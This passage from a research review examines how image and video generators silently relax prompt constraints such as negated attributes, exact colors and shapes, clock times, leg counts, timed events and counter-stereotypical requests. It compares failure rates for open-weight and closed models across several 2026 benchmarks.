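Most exclusions in benchmarks concern whole objects, but real users often exclude attributes. Huang and colleagues found 62 exclusions among 10,000 prompts that people had written for image generators, and most exclude an attribute of the subject, as in "faceless" or "without laces". All eight generators failed more often on these 62 than on the exclusions the researchers had composed from templates.

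*NegT2IBench* (Elfatairy, Bravo and colleagues, 2026) tests this kind of negation directly, using 4,800 prompts about everyday objects. Each prompt has up to two statements that must hold and up to two that must not. Eleven open-weight model configurations each generated four images per prompt, for a total of 211,200 images. Object detectors and other vision models then checked each requirement separately.

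Two kinds of false success could distort such a test. A generator could succeed by accident, since cups rarely fly and almost any picture satisfies "a cup that is not flying", even if the generator ignored the word "not". To limit this, a language model selected only attributes and relations that were plausible for the objects, or unusual but possible to draw, so that the negation rules out something that could reasonably appear. A generator could also satisfy "a non-wooden bench" by leaving out the bench, so the benchmark counts an image as correct only if every named object is present.

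Elfatairy and colleagues also kept the number of objects and statements the same in the positive and negated versions, so an extra object cannot explain a drop in accuracy. With a single statement in the prompt, negation changed accuracy as follows:

| What the prompt specifies | Positive version | Negated version | Change in accuracy (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Color | a red cup | a non-red cup | −53.7 |
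| Material | a glass cup | a non-glass cup | −17.0 |
| Relative size | bigger than | not bigger than | −16.6 |
| Direction | above | not above | −14.6 |
| Proximity | far from | not far from | −2.6 |
| Depth | in front of | not in front of | +2.3 |

For color, accuracy fell from 85.0% on positive prompts to 31.3% on negated ones. The benchmark uses ten colors, so a generator that chose among them at random would satisfy "a non-red cup" about 90% of the time. Missing or extra cups cannot explain the shortfall, since the models handled 85% of the positive prompts correctly. The word "red" itself seems to make the models more likely to draw a red cup.

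Two details weaken that conclusion somewhat. First, a plausible color for an object is often its usual one, so some failures may simply show the default. Elfatairy and colleagues acknowledge that they lack a control prompt that leaves out the color, which would show how often the object has the forbidden color anyway. Second, if the named color scores nearly as high as the best match, the scoring rule passes the image on the positive test but fails it on the negated one. The rule for material has no such margin, and the drop for material is much smaller.

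Accuracy on proximity barely fell under negation, from 45.8% to 43.2%, but the models may be ignoring distance in both versions. The benchmark classifies every pair of objects as either near or far, so a generator that ignored the distance words would be right about half the time, minus the images with missing or surplus objects. The measured accuracies are close to that level, so the small drop doesn't show that generators understand "not far from". Across the six categories, those with higher accuracy on positive statements lost more under negation (a rank correlation of 0.94), and Elfatairy and colleagues warn that a large drop may partly reflect a high starting point.

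The small gain for depth comes mostly from the scoring. When two objects are at a similar distance from the camera, the evaluator assigns neither "in front of" nor "behind", so the positive statement fails and the negated one passes. Of the successful negated depth statements, 55.5% passed this way.

Of 280,067 statements that failed, 41.5% were negated statements for which the image showed the forbidden attribute or relation. For color, the figure was 61%. Broken positive statements made up 25.9% of all failures, and most of the rest involved objects that were missing or appeared too many times. In prompts with one positive and one negated statement, the negated one caused 43% of the failures and the positive one 26%. Because both statements were in the same prompt, differences in difficulty between prompts cannot explain the gap.

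### Whether the text encoder loses the "no"

One possible explanation for all this is that the text encoder discards the negation before it reaches the denoiser. In a relevant test, Elfatairy and colleagues ran Stable Diffusion 1.5, an older open-weight model, with its normal text encoder and then with NegationCLIP, an encoder trained to handle negated captions. Overall accuracy rose only from 14.5% to 14.9% with NegationCLIP, less than the benchmark's margin of about 0.7 points for chance variation. On prompts with a single negated statement, accuracy rose from 44.1% to 44.3%.

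Elfatairy and colleagues call the comparison only suggestive, because the run with the normal encoder used a guidance scale of 9.0 and the run with NegationCLIP used 7.5. Stable Diffusion 1.5 is also a poor model for finding an effect. It did better on single negated statements than on positive ones (44.1% against 36.1%), so most of its errors probably have causes other than negation. Its denoiser was also trained with the original encoder and may be unable to use a distinction that appears only in the new one.

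Huang and colleagues examined the encoders of newer models more directly. They trained a linear probe, a simple classifier, to distinguish each original prompt from its control using only the encoder's vector for the target word. For "book", the probe classified the vector as coming from either "no book in sight" or "a book in sight". Chance accuracy was 50%, and they tested the probe on target words that were not in its training data.

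On negation prompts, the probe was right 95% to 100% of the time across the four encoders that FLUX.1-dev, SD3.5-Large and Qwen-Image use. It was right 81% to 92% of the time for mental states and 87% to 94% for figures of speech. The encoders' output therefore differs between an excluded book and a requested one. How clearly the probe separated a pair of prompts was not consistently related to how often the image failed.

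A probe can find information in a form that the denoiser never learned to use, so these scores do not prove that the denoiser can use the negation. Qwen-Image allows a more intuitive check because its text encoder is a vision-language model that can answer questions. Huang and colleagues asked the encoder whether the target would be visible in an image that matched the prompt. It correctly answered "no" for every exclusion prompt, yet Qwen-Image drew the excluded object in 64% of its images. For exclusions, the main problem seems to be how the denoiser uses the text. One possible reason is that training captions mostly name what a picture contains, so training includes few examples of leaving a named thing out, but neither team examined the captions.

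For hidden objects, by contrast, the probe scored only 53% to 62%, close to chance, and Qwen-Image's encoder output the correct answer, that the object would be out of sight, for just 56% of the prompts. The encoder may be causing these failures. However, the probe used only the vector for the target word, and the denoiser also receives the vectors for words such as "closed", which could contain the missing information.

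## How exact numbers, layouts and timed events become approximate

Some constraints involve only ordinary elements and exclude nothing, but allow very little variation. Examples are a clock showing 2:35 and a picture split at 31.5% of its width. A generator can include every element and still break the constraint, because only one arrangement is correct and many wrong ones look just as natural.

### Colors, splits and shapes

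Li and colleagues ran several case studies of such requests on Qwen-Image. One was the 31.5% split that came back as near halves. In another, they gave the exact code of a color and added a remark about what has that color. The picture stayed closer to the code when the remark matched common knowledge ("the typical color of a rusted iron plate") than when it conflicted with the code ("the color of a fresh potato") or described the color as random. However, the base prompt as printed specifies #9966CC, a purple that rusted iron does not have, so it is unclear which color the comparison used.

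Their benchmark, Violin, measures exactness on a larger scale, with 7,745 samples in three tasks. The generator must fill a picture with one or two named colors, draw a white shape of a given size at a given position, or black out the part of a photograph that a mask marks. Violin does not include the 31.5% split, since its two-color prompts specify even halves.

For each sample, a program creates the correct picture and compares the generator's output with it. Two measures for color give the distance from the target color, one in plain red, green and blue values and one adjusted to human vision. Three others detect unevenness, edges and fine texture in what should be a flat surface. For shapes, the program checks overlap with the correct shape, the position of the center, the size, the outline and the evenness of the fill. All the measures run from 0 to 1, and higher is worse. The size error,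 for example, is

$$d_{\text{size}} = \min\left(\left|\frac{a}{a^{*}} - 1\right|,\; 1\right)$$

where $a$ is the share of the picture that the shape covers and $a^{*}$ is the correct share. If the prompt asks for a circle with a diameter of 20% of the width and the generator draws one of 22%, the area is 1.21 times too large and the error is 0.21. Any diameter above about 28% gets the maximum error of 1.

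| Model | Access | Distance from the named color | Unevenness of the color | Size error of shapes | Outline error of shapes | Mean error on shapes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FLUX.1 | open-weight | 0.206 | 0.064 | 0.703 | 0.167 | 0.407 |
| FLUX.2 | open-weight | 0.123 | 0.044 | 0.659 | 0.004 | 0.304 |
| Z-Image | open-weight | 0.135 | 0.078 | 0.686 | 0.002 | 0.376 |
| Qwen-Image | open-weight | 0.122 | 0.047 | 0.630 | 0.001 | 0.337 |
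| Nano Banana 2 | closed | 0.126 | 0.033 | 0.597 | 0.046 | 0.282 |
| Seedream 5 | closed | 0.134 | 0.015 | 0.376 | 0.006 | 0.207 |
| GPT-Image-2 | closed | 0.137 | 0.006 | 0.278 | 0.003 | 0.134 |

Li and colleagues conclude that closed models are generally more exact. This is clearly true for shapes, where nearly every model draws the right kind of shape but models differ greatly in its size. For color, the closed models produce flatter surfaces but come no closer to the target color than FLUX.2 or Qwen-Image.

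Part of the color error also comes from the benchmark's definitions. Its target for "black" is a dark gray with red, green and blue values of 43, 41 and 43, so a perfectly black picture counts as wrong. A second set of prompts avoids this problem by giving the colors as codes. On single-color pictures, FLUX.1's distance from the target rose from 0.206 with names to 0.364 with codes, although its surfaces were slightly more even. Qwen-Image's rose from 0.122 to 0.156. Codes are more precise than names, but both models followed them less closely, perhaps because codes are scarce in training captions.

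Li and colleagues attribute these failures to training on rich, attractive pictures. They think this training favors texture, complexity and symmetry, and that the model cannot suppress these tendencies when asked for something plain. They also think more data alone is unlikely to solve the problem. These are hypotheses, since they did not test a different architecture or training objective, and one of their own results suggests that data matters for some models. They gave two open-weight models a short round of extra training on single-color pictures, and the mean color error fell from 0.191 to 0.045 for Janus-Pro-1.5 but only from 0.217 to 0.212 for OmniGen2.

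### Clocks, glasses and legs

Clocks are a useful test because the angles of the two hands show whether the generator followed the instruction. They also have a well-known default time, since watch advertisements usually show ten past ten.

Güzelant, Sunagad and colleagues (2026), in *Continuous Angular Control in Text-to-Image Generation via Geometric Token Encoding*, asked four open-weight models for clocks set to each quarter hour, in 20 styles per time. The models were FLUX.1 and three versions of Stable Diffusion (2.1, 3.5 and SDXL). Both hands were within 6° of the right position on fewer than 1% of the clocks. According to three automatic clock readers, the average error of a hand was about 90°, the same as for hands pointing in random directions, so the requested time had almost no influence on the picture.

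Those four models are old by 2026 standards. In *It's Always 10:10*, Cazzaniga (2026) tested 20 current models in October 2026, using prompts for three identical clocks in a row. When the prompt gave no time, all three clocks showed 10:10 in 69% of the images. When it gave the times 2:35, 6:50 and 11:20 in digits, that share fell to 21%, but all three clocks were correct in only 34% of the images. Describing the position of each hand in words did not help.

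Accuracy varied sharply between models. GPT 2.5 Flare, GPT 2.5 Sunburst and Seedream 5 Pro drew all three requested clock times correctly in all 27 of their images with digits. Flux.2 Max, Flux.2 Pro and MAI Image 2.5 set every clock to 10:10, whether or not the prompt gave a time.

The 34% also depends on a generous standard. Cazzaniga accepted a minute hand up to five minutes (30°) off and an hour hand up to 0.6 hours off. Halving these tolerances lowered the share of fully correct images to 19%. AI models read the clocks, and the two main models agreed on 96% of them, but no person has checked a sample of the readings they agreed on.

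In an earlier pilot, six images showed the requested time as text, for example in the date window of a watch, but the hands still pointed to 10:10.

There is much less evidence on full glasses. *It's Always 10:10* mentions the full wine glass as another case of a persistent default but does not test it. *Improving Physical Object State Representation in Text-to-Image Generative Systems* (2025) shows closed models failing on prompts such as "The cup is filled to the brim with hot coffee." These are individual examples from 2025 or earlier, and there appears to be no published failure rate for 2026 models. The clock results vary so much between models that these older examples are a poor guide to how current models behave.

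For animals with an unusual number of legs, there is recent but indirect evidence. Wang, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *In-Context Learning Can Help Vision-Language Models Overcome Training Priors*, needed pictures that contradict common expectations, so they had Google's Gemini edit ordinary ones. Two annotators, who did not know the intended answer, then labeled each result. The researchers kept a picture only if both annotators chose the intended answer and approved its quality:

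| Edit | Accepted | Candidates | Share accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unusual shape of a traffic sign | 120 | 133 | 90.2% |
| Unusual color of an animal | 120 | 135 | 88.9% |
| Object facing up or down | 80 | 158 | 50.6% |
| Unusual spatial relation | 80 | 208 | 38.5% |
| Unusual number of legs | 110 | 302 | 36.4% |

Some of the rejected pictures are blurred or ambiguous, so not all of them show an animal with its usual number of legs. Stop signs are almost always octagons, just as dogs almost always have four legs, but Gemini still changed the shape of a sign far more reliably than the number of legs. A strong association with one familiar form therefore does not fully explain the difficulty. Adding a leg also requires fitting a new part into the body.

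Automatic judges can distort measurements of this kind. *Vision Language Models are Biased* (2025) tested five vision-language models on images of birds with three legs and mammals with five, and their counts were right only 2.12% of the time. If a generator drew a five-legged dog as asked, a judge with this weakness would probably count four legs and wrongly record a failure.

Apples, unlike legs, have no familiar number. *Text-to-Image Diffusion Models Cannot Count, and Prompt Refinement Cannot Help* (2025) gives one right-or-wrong result for each of 15 models at each number of apples from 1 to 15. Twelve models drew four apples correctly, but only three drew five. Above ten, 2 of 75 attempts succeeded. These models date from early 2025 or before, and *LogicVal* covers counting in newer ones. Li and colleagues found that models asked for exactly ten white dots often drew 15 or more. In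 both cases the failure looks more like a loss of precision than a return to a common scene.

### Events that must happen late in a clip

A video prompt can also specify when something happens. In the sandcastle example, the wave should flatten the castle only later in the clip. Mochi left the castle standing, and HunyuanVideo generated breaking waves that never reached it.

*TPD* attributes this to the early-scene prior. A sandcastle on a beach is a common and self-consistent scene, and its description dominates the whole clip, including the frames in which the wave should arrive. The words about the wave affect the denoiser's prediction, but too weakly to change the scene. According to *TPD*, the opening scene captures the attention between the text and the frames. This is less certain because the paper's main experiments alter the guidance update and do not measure attention.

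The demand measurements support the idea of a weak response. The sandcastle prompt has low demand, meaning that adding the wave barely changes the prediction. More generally, Kang and Zwicker found that timed prompts that failed had lower demand than those that succeeded. Demand correlated only weakly with failure, at −0.116 on Mochi, −0.267 on HunyuanVideo and a near-zero −0.043 on CogVideoX.

The obvious response to a weak signal is to amplify it with a larger guidance scale. The change that the whole prompt makes to the prediction has two parts. With $p$ for the request and $p^\circ$ for the default prompt, here a sandcastle on a beach with no wave:

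$$\epsilon(x_t,t,p) - \epsilon(x_t,t) = \underbrace{\left[\epsilon(x_t,t,p^\circ) - \epsilon(x_t,t)\right]}_{\text{castle and beach}} + \underbrace{\left[\epsilon(x_t,t,p) - \epsilon(x_t,t,p^\circ)\right]}_{\text{the wave}}$$

The guidance scale multiplies both parts, so raising it leaves the wave just as weak compared with the intact castle. If the castle's part has a length of 10 and the wave's part a length of 2, raising the scale by half makes them 15 and 3.

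Increasing the scale on Mochi fixed 32.8% of the timed prompts that had failed but broke 38.6% of those that had succeeded. The overall failure rate rose from 49.5% to 52.7%, a change small enough to be due to chance. *TPD* concludes that the problem is direction rather than magnitude.

The sum above cannot fully explain the difference, because it applies equally to the snowy beach, and a larger scale did help with rare compositions. Kang and Zwicker argue that timing is the reason, because a scale that is the same for every frame cannot strengthen the wave only in the second half of the clip.

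This argument is incomplete because the denoiser's prediction already differs from frame to frame, and multiplying every frame by the same number preserves those differences. When Kang and Zwicker computed demand frame by frame, it was higher in the later frames on two of the three models. On HunyuanVideo it began to rise near the middle of the clip, about where the events belong. The models seem to encode some information about when the event should happen, and a larger scale should amplify that too.

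TPD's correction adds the missing direction back to the guidance. A variant that applies this correction equally to all frames gives better evidence that timing matters. With this variant, water reached the sandcastle in the first frame. Across the test set, the late event was still missing from 47.8% of clips, only slightly fewer than the 49.5% without any correction. Concentrating the correction on the late frames worked much better.

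Timing may not be the only difficulty. Many of these prompts also require one thing to change another, and TPD did worst on that group. A useful control would be a prompt in which the wave is already flattening the castle when the clip begins. If generators fail on that too, the collapse itself is hard to draw.

### Separating a default from a limit of precision

With late events, as with rare compositions, the model responds weakly to the difficult part and produces a common scene without it. Wrong exact values have at least two possible causes. The generator may tend strongly toward one familiar version, or it may be unable to turn a number into a position, an angle or a quantity. A single picture often fits both explanations. For example, half and half is the most conventional way to divide a picture, but it is also a likely result if the figure of 31.5% has no effect.

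One way to test whether a default toward 10:10 explains a generator's errors is to leave the time out of the prompt. Flux.2 Pro drew 10:10 whether or not the prompt gave a time, which is consistent with a strong default. On one of the two platforms that Cazzaniga used, only 2 of Ideogram 4.5's 54 clocks showed 10:10 when the prompt gave no time, yet when it gave the times in digits, none of the 18 images had all three right. A pull toward 10:10 is therefore very unlikely to be the main reason for Ideogram's errors. When the prompt included a drawing of the dials, 17 of 18 images were correct, so Ideogram could draw the times but failed to convert written times into hand angles.

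Güzelant and colleagues found the same weak step in Stable Diffusion 2.1. Extra training with ordinary text prompts left its accuracy on clocks below 1%. When they converted the angles of the clock hands into special inputs and trained the model to use them, accuracy rose to between 63% and 78%, depending on who or what read the clocks.

Varying the requested value can also show whether a generator follows it imprecisely or not at all. An imprecise generator should still tend to draw a larger slice of pizza when a larger one is requested. Güzelant and colleagues requested 71 different fractions of round objects, and the four older models usually returned a whole object or a conventional slice. The correlation between the requested and drawn fractions was between −0.005 and 0.012, so the number had no measurable effect on these models' output.

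No comparable series exists for the 31.5% split, because Li and colleagues tried only 50%, 31.5% and 33.3% on Qwen-Image. In a supplementary test with 13%, most models again divided the picture in half, which suggests that they default to an even split. Requesting 40%, 60% and 70% would test this further. Results scattered around each requested value would indicate limited precision, while an even split every time would mean that the requested number has little effect.

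Another option is to replace an object's name with a description. *Are Text-to-Image Models Inductivist Turkeys?* (Lei, Pu and colleagues, 2026) compared prompts that follow ordinary laws of nature with prompts that change a law and state the visible result. Every model scored lower on the changed version, though the scoring rule exaggerates the gap somewhat because it gives a changed scene zero whenever the model did badly on the ordinary one. Scores on the changed scenes improved when the researchers replaced familiar names with descriptions, which suggests that the names evoke the usual appearance. The same substitution could be tried on clocks. If a generator sets the hands correctly on "a round dial with two pointers" but not on "a clock", the word "clock" is probably triggering the 10:10 pose.

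## How often open and closed models do it

Cazzaniga's clock prompts produced failure rates from 0% to 100%, depending on the model. Rates also vary widely between test suites, because each suite covers different constraints and most use prompts chosen for their difficulty. The table below gives the main measurements as the share of outputs that failed. Most come from studies introduced earlier. The table also includes *IMPLICIT-Bench* (Dai, Liu and colleagues, 2026), which tested whether an explicit request can overcome a stereotyped default, such as a furniture mover who is always a man.

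| Study | Prompts | Judge | Open-weight models | Closed models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Huang and colleagues, Nov 2026 | 698 prompts, four situations | Claude Opus 5 | 53–73% | 41–49% |
| Huang and colleagues, Nov 2026 | 200 exclusions from templates | Claude Opus 5 | 34–64% | 2–12% |
| Huang and colleagues, Nov 2026 | 62 exclusions by real users | Claude Opus 5 | 67–72% | 28–55% |
| Huang and colleagues, Nov 2026 | 186 hidden objects or texts | Claude Opus 5 | 75–89% | 69–95% |
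| Elfatairy and colleagues, Oct 2026 | 600 templated prompts, one negated statement each | Object detectors and other vision models | 45–71% | no data |
| *LogicVal*, Oct 2026 | 355 templated prompts, one constraint each | Two annotators | 97–98% (retrained) | 15–42% |
| *LogicVal*, Oct 2026 | 25 prompts, three constraints each | Two annotators | 100% (retrained) | 52–80% |
| *LogicVal*, Oct 2026 | 25 prompts, six constraints each | Two annotators | 100% (retrained) | 80–100% |
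| Dai and colleagues, Sept 2026 | Requests against a strong stereotyped default | Qwen3-VL | 46% (Qwen-Image) | no data |
| Kang and Zwicker, May 2026 | 400 rare compositions, video | GPT-4o | 38–52% | no data |
| Kang and Zwicker, Nov 2026 | Exclusions, video | VLM judge | 37% (Mochi) | no data |
| Kang and Zwicker, Nov 2026 | Timed events, video | VLM judge | 50% (Mochi) | no data |

### Why an average would mislead

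Most of these suites use prompts chosen to make models fail. Kang and Zwicker say that every one of their prompts was written to provoke a failure, so the rates overstate how often failures happen in ordinary use. Huang and colleagues had annotators write the prompts about mental states, figures of speech and hidden objects, then generated three images for each with Google's Gemini. They kept a prompt only if at least one of its three images was an over-realization. Dai and colleagues began with 4,705 sets of prompts and kept the 1,831 for which Qwen-Image already leaned toward the stereotype.

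The studies also define failure differently. Huang and colleagues check only for the object that should be absent, so a picture with the wrong number of dogs can still pass. Elfatairy and colleagues fail a picture if any named object is missing or appears too many times, and *LogicVal* requires the right total number of objects. For rare compositions, Kang and Zwicker's judge checks for the default scene, so it could miss a clip that breaks the prompt in another way, such as a black frame.

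Four of the studies tested Qwen-Image. It failed on 46% of requests that went against a strong stereotype, 64% of templated exclusions, 65% of single negated statements and 98% of *LogicVal*'s single constraints. These figures average 68%, but that average does not describe any real use of the model.

### Exclusions and hidden objects

The rates of Huang and colleagues are the most useful for comparing open and closed systems, because all eight generators received the same prompts:

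| Model | Access | All four situations | Exclusions from templates | Exclusions by users | Hidden objects |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ideogram v3 | closed | 41% | 8% | 55% | 83% |
| GPT-Image-1.5 | closed | 43% | 2% | 28% | 69% |
| Nano Banana | closed | 49% | 12% | 38% | 95% |
| FLUX.1-dev | open-weight | 53% | 43% | 70% | 75% |
| SD3.5-Medium | open-weight | 54% | 34% | 69% | 78% |
| OmniGen2 | open-weight | 61% | 51% | 67% | 81% |
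| SD3.5-Large | open-weight | 68% | 64% | 70% | 76% |
| Qwen-Image | open-weight | 73% | 64% | 72% | 89% |

The column for all four situations includes figures of speech, where an extra object often breaks no constraint. The columns for exclusions and hidden objects therefore measure broken constraints better.

Closed systems are much better than open ones at leaving out an object that a template excludes, such as a horse in a bathroom, but they have no such advantage with hidden objects. Nano Banana showed the object or text that should have been hidden in 95% of its images, the worst result of the eight systems. Selection partly explains this, because Nano Banana is a Gemini model and the prompts in this group are ones that Gemini had failed. On hidden objects in users' own prompts, it ranked sixth of the eight systems, which all failed on 74% to 88% of the images.

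Closed systems fail much more often on exclusions written by users than on templated ones. GPT-Image-1.5's failure rate rose from 2% to 28%, and Ideogram's from 8% to 55%. Most of the user-written prompts exclude attributes, so a low failure rate on templates is weak evidence that a system will handle them well. Each rate on user-written prompts comes from only about 60 images, so it could be off by 11 or 12 percentage points by chance.

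### An estimate from users' own prompts

Huang and colleagues also provide the best available data for estimating how often ordinary users encounter these failures. They drew 10,000 prompts at random from two public collections, DiffusionDB and Pick-a-Pic, and classified them by wording, without checking whether any generator failed on them. Of these, 202, or 2%, fell into one of the four situations. To get enough examples of the rarer situations, they added 195 prompts about mental states and hidden objects, for a total of 397.

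| Situation | Prompts among the 10,000 | Failure rate, automatic judge | Failure rate after human check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exclusion | 62 | 60% | 51% |
| Mental state | 3 | 51% | 42% |
| Figure of speech | 129 | 28% | 26% |
| Hidden object | 8 | 80% | 68% |

These rates pool all eight systems. For the human check, one researcher relabeled a sample of images without seeing the automatic labels, and the team used the differences to correct the rates. The corrections are rough because the sample contained only 34 images of exclusions.

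Multiplying each count by its corrected rate gives the expected number of failures among the 10,000 prompts:

$$62 \times 0.51 + 3 \times 0.42 + 129 \times 0.26 + 8 \times 0.68 \approx 72$$

An average system from this group would therefore over-realize about 0.7% of the prompts. Nearly half of those cases involve figures of speech. About 37, or slightly less than 0.4% of all prompts, involve broken exclusions or exposed hidden objects.

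This estimate covers only part of silent constraint relaxation. It leaves out rare compositions, counts, exact values and timed events, and there appears to be no comparable estimate for any of them. The classification also depended on cue words such as "without" and "hidden", so it missed prompts that imply a hidden side without mentioning it. For example, a person reading a letter should usually face the page, not the camera. Both collections date from 2023 or earlier, and people may now write longer and more exact requests.

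The estimate helps to interpret the high rates in the test suites. Users who often write "faceless" or "without laces" will see this failure regularly, even on a closed system, but users who never exclude anything may rarely see it.

### Accuracy on negated attributes and relations

Elfatairy and colleagues tested more open-weight models but no closed ones. They report accuracy, the share of images that meet the whole prompt, so higher is better.

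| Model | One positive statement | One negated statement | Two of each | All prompts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BLIP3-o NEXT | 67.2% | 48.7% | 6.2% | 31.4% |
| FLUX.2-dev | 76.3% | 42.6% | 6.4% | 31.3% |
| HunyuanImage-2.1 | 66.2% | 44.7% | 8.4% | 30.3% |
| Janus-Pro-7B | 55.2% | 54.8% | 4.7% | 26.6% |
| FLUX.2-klein-9B | 72.8% | 29.0% | 4.8% | 26.6% |
| Qwen-Image | 67.5% | 35.2% | 5.2% | 26.0% |
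| SD3.5-Large | 57.9% | 47.5% | 3.8% | 24.6% |
| Z-Image-Turbo | 63.7% | 31.4% | 4.9% | 24.6% |
| HiDream-I1 | 54.8% | 43.9% | 4.1% | 24.0% |
| Stable Diffusion 1.5 with NegationCLIP | 35.7% | 44.3% | 0.5% | 14.9% |
| Stable Diffusion 1.5 | 36.1% | 44.1% | 0.5% | 14.5% |

A model's accuracy on ordinary requests is a poor predictor of its accuracy on negated ones. FLUX.2-klein-9B had the second-highest accuracy on a single positive statement but the lowest on a single negated one. Janus-Pro-7B ranked near the bottom on positive statements and first on negated ones. Both models scored 26.6% overall, so the overall score doesn't show this difference.

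A model that often fails to draw requested attributes will satisfy more negated statements by chance, so Janus-Pro-7B's lead doesn't prove that it handles negation better.

Accuracy falls steeply as prompts get longer. No model exceeded 8.4% on prompts with two positive and two negated statements. These prompts also name more objects, so some failures come from missing or extra objects rather than mishandled negation. Some models also ran in reduced form. FLUX.2-dev and HiDream-I1 used compressed 4-bit weights, and HunyuanImage-2.1 was a distilled version.

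### Requests against a stereotyped default

Studies of rare compositions usually rely on a language model's prediction of what the generator shows by default. Dai and colleagues measured the default by generating each scene from a prompt that left out the disputed attribute. For example, they requested "a mover helping with relocation", then the same scene with a man and with a woman. They took the stereotypes from two collections that other researchers had built to test language models. Qwen-Image generated three images per prompt, and a VLM judge, Qwen3-VL, labeled the attribute each image showed.

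When the prompt left the attribute open, 52% of the images showed the stereotype and 5% showed its opposite. These images break no constraint, but they show the model's default. When the prompt named the attribute, Qwen-Image followed 72% of the requests that matched the stereotype and 48% of those that contradicted it.

The difference was largest in scenes with the strongest default, where all three images from the open prompt showed the stereotype. In those scenes, the model followed 97% of requests for the stereotype and 54% of requests for its opposite. When asked for the opposite, it drew the stereotype in 31% of images. For "a woman mover helping with relocation", it drew a man in every sampled image.

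In these failures, the model returns to the default it produced for the same scene, which is more direct evidence of substitution than the snowy beach comparisons. Stable Diffusion 3 shows the same pattern as Qwen-Image. When Dai and colleagues grouped the scenes by the strength of Stable Diffusion 3's defaults, the stereotype appeared in 48% of its images for contradictory requests where its default was strongest, and in 4% where it had none.

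However, Qwen-Image followed contradictory requests about as often in scenes with a strong default as in scenes with a weaker one, near 53% of the time in both. In scenes with no default, it followed only about 38% of them, and most failures showed neither attribute, perhaps because many of those attributes are hard to draw or recognize. As the default got stronger, requests for the stereotype became easier, and failed requests for the opposite were more likely to show the stereotype. The comparison is only a correlation, since scenes with strong and weak defaults differ in other ways.

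Closed models have similar defaults on these prompts. On a 0-to-5 scale of how strongly an image shows the stereotype, GPT Image 2 averaged 3.5 and Nano Banana 2 averaged 3.2, compared with 3.4 for Qwen-Image. Dai and colleagues gave the closed models only the open prompts, so they did not measure whether these defaults override an explicit request. Nano Banana 2 also failed visibly on 21% of the prompts, mostly ones about race, religion or profession, by returning no image.

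### Several constraints at once

*LogicVal* covers newer closed models and constraints with a strict logical form. Each scene contains three to nine objects. Each object is a rubber or metal cube, cylinder or sphere in one of eight colors. The prompt divides the picture into four regions, gives the total number of objects, and then lists one or more constraints. These range from "A red object is in the scene" to "Every cube object has a sphere object behind it".

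Two annotators recorded the objects in each image without seeing the prompt, and a logic program then checked whether the recorded scene satisfied it. The success rates were:

| Model | One constraint | Three constraints | Six constraints |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini-3-Pro-Image | 85% | 48% | 20% |
| GPT-Image-2 | 58% | 20% | 0% |
| FLUX.1-dev (retrained) | 3% | 0% | 0% |
| Qwen-Image (retrained) | 2% | 0% | 0% |

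In many of its failures, GPT-Image-2 satisfied the constraint but drew the wrong total number of objects. When the researchers ignored the total, its success rate on single constraints rose from 58% to 83%, while Gemini's rose only from 85% to 89%. Some prompts required comparing quantities, such as drawing as many spheres as red objects. Gemini succeeded on all of them, compared with 40% for GPT-Image-2.

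Both models had the most trouble with rules that apply to every object in a certain position. One such rule, "Only objects that are red can be to the right of any object", requires every object except the leftmost to be red. GPT-Image-2 failed on all five prompts of this form, and Gemini succeeded on one.

Some decline with additional constraints is inevitable, because each one is another chance to fail. A simple calculation shows how much to expect. Let $q$ be the success rate on a constraint when the object count is ignored, and let $r$ be the share of those successes that also have the right count. If constraints succeed or fail independently, the success rate for $m$ constraints is

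$$P(m) = r\,q^{m}$$

For Gemini, $q$ is 0.89 and $r$ is about 0.95, so the predicted rates are 67% for three constraints and 47% for six. For GPT-Image-2, $q$ is 0.83 and $r$ is about 0.70, so the predicted rates are 40% and 23%. The measured rates are lower in all four cases. With only 25 prompts in each group, chance could explain the shortfall for three constraints but is unlikely to explain it for six. Either combining constraints adds difficulty, or the longer prompts happen to contain harder constraints. *LogicVal* did not balance constraint types across the longer prompts.

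To save money, the researchers ran GPT-Image-2 at its low quality setting and Gemini at a resolution of about 1,000 pixels, with one image per prompt. Better settings or several attempts could raise these rates.

The open-weight results are even harder to interpret because the researchers had trained FLUX.1-dev and Qwen-Image further on pictures of such scenes, so the rates do not describe the released models. After this training, 51% of Qwen-Image's pictures for single constraints contained deformed or unrecognizable objects, compared with 14% of FLUX.1-dev's. Poor rendering explains some of Qwen-Image's failures, but few of FLUX.1-dev's.

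### Video generators

The available violation rates for video come from older open-weight models, all from 2024. Kang and Zwicker generated one clip for each of 400 rare compositions, such as the snowy beach, and GPT-4o identified the common scene instead in 47% of the clips from Mochi, 38% from HunyuanVideo and 52% from CogVideoX. Each rate has a margin of error of about 5 percentage points, so HunyuanVideo's lower rate probably reflects a real difference. No person checked GPT-4o's verdicts, and the default prompts describing the common scenes came from the same family of models as GPT-4o.

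No published study appears to report how often Veo, Sora, Kling, Seedance or recent versions of Wan break a constraint when the prompt asks for a rare composition, an exclusion or a timed event. *Sci-VBench* (2026) tests 16 video models, including Sora 2, Veo 3.1, Kling 2.6, Seedance 2.0 and Wan 2.6, but it measures scientific knowledge and reasoning, and it gives average scores instead of the share of clips that break a constraint.

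*Seedance 2.0* (2026), ByteDance's report on its own model, scores how well several closed models follow prompts. For framing and composition, the average scores were 3.50 for Sora 2 Pro, 3.25 for Kling 3.0, 3.13 for Seedance 2.0 and 3.00 for Veo 3.1. These averages cannot be converted into violation rates. On a five-point scale, for instance, an average of 3 could mean that every clip partly followed the prompt, or that half followed it fully and half not at all.

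Current models may do much better than those of 2024, but no published measurement seems to show by how much. The image results are a weak substitute for one, since closed image systems did well on some constraints and badly on others.

### Adding an explicit exclusion

Some failures might disappear if the user stated the exclusion. In the test by Huang and colleagues described earlier, GPT-Image-1.5 included the object in 89% of its mental-state images, but in only 14% when the prompt had an added sentence such as "No tiger should appear in the image." The added sentence did not help the open-weight models.

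GPT-Image-1.5's improvement is even clearer if thought bubbles and similar devices are allowed, as they are under the original prompts. Its failure rate on mental states then falls from 61% to 4%. It also declined eight of the prompts with the added sentence. GPT-Image-1.5 was the only closed system in this test.

The added sentence made the failure harder to notice in one open-weight model, SD3.5-Medium. The model drew the object in 87% of its mental-state images, almost the same share as before. But the object was prominent and beside the person in only 44% of the images, down from 66%, while the share with a small, distant or background object rose from 21% to 43%. The other open-weight models showed no comparable change. Each of these figures is based on 100 images or fewer.

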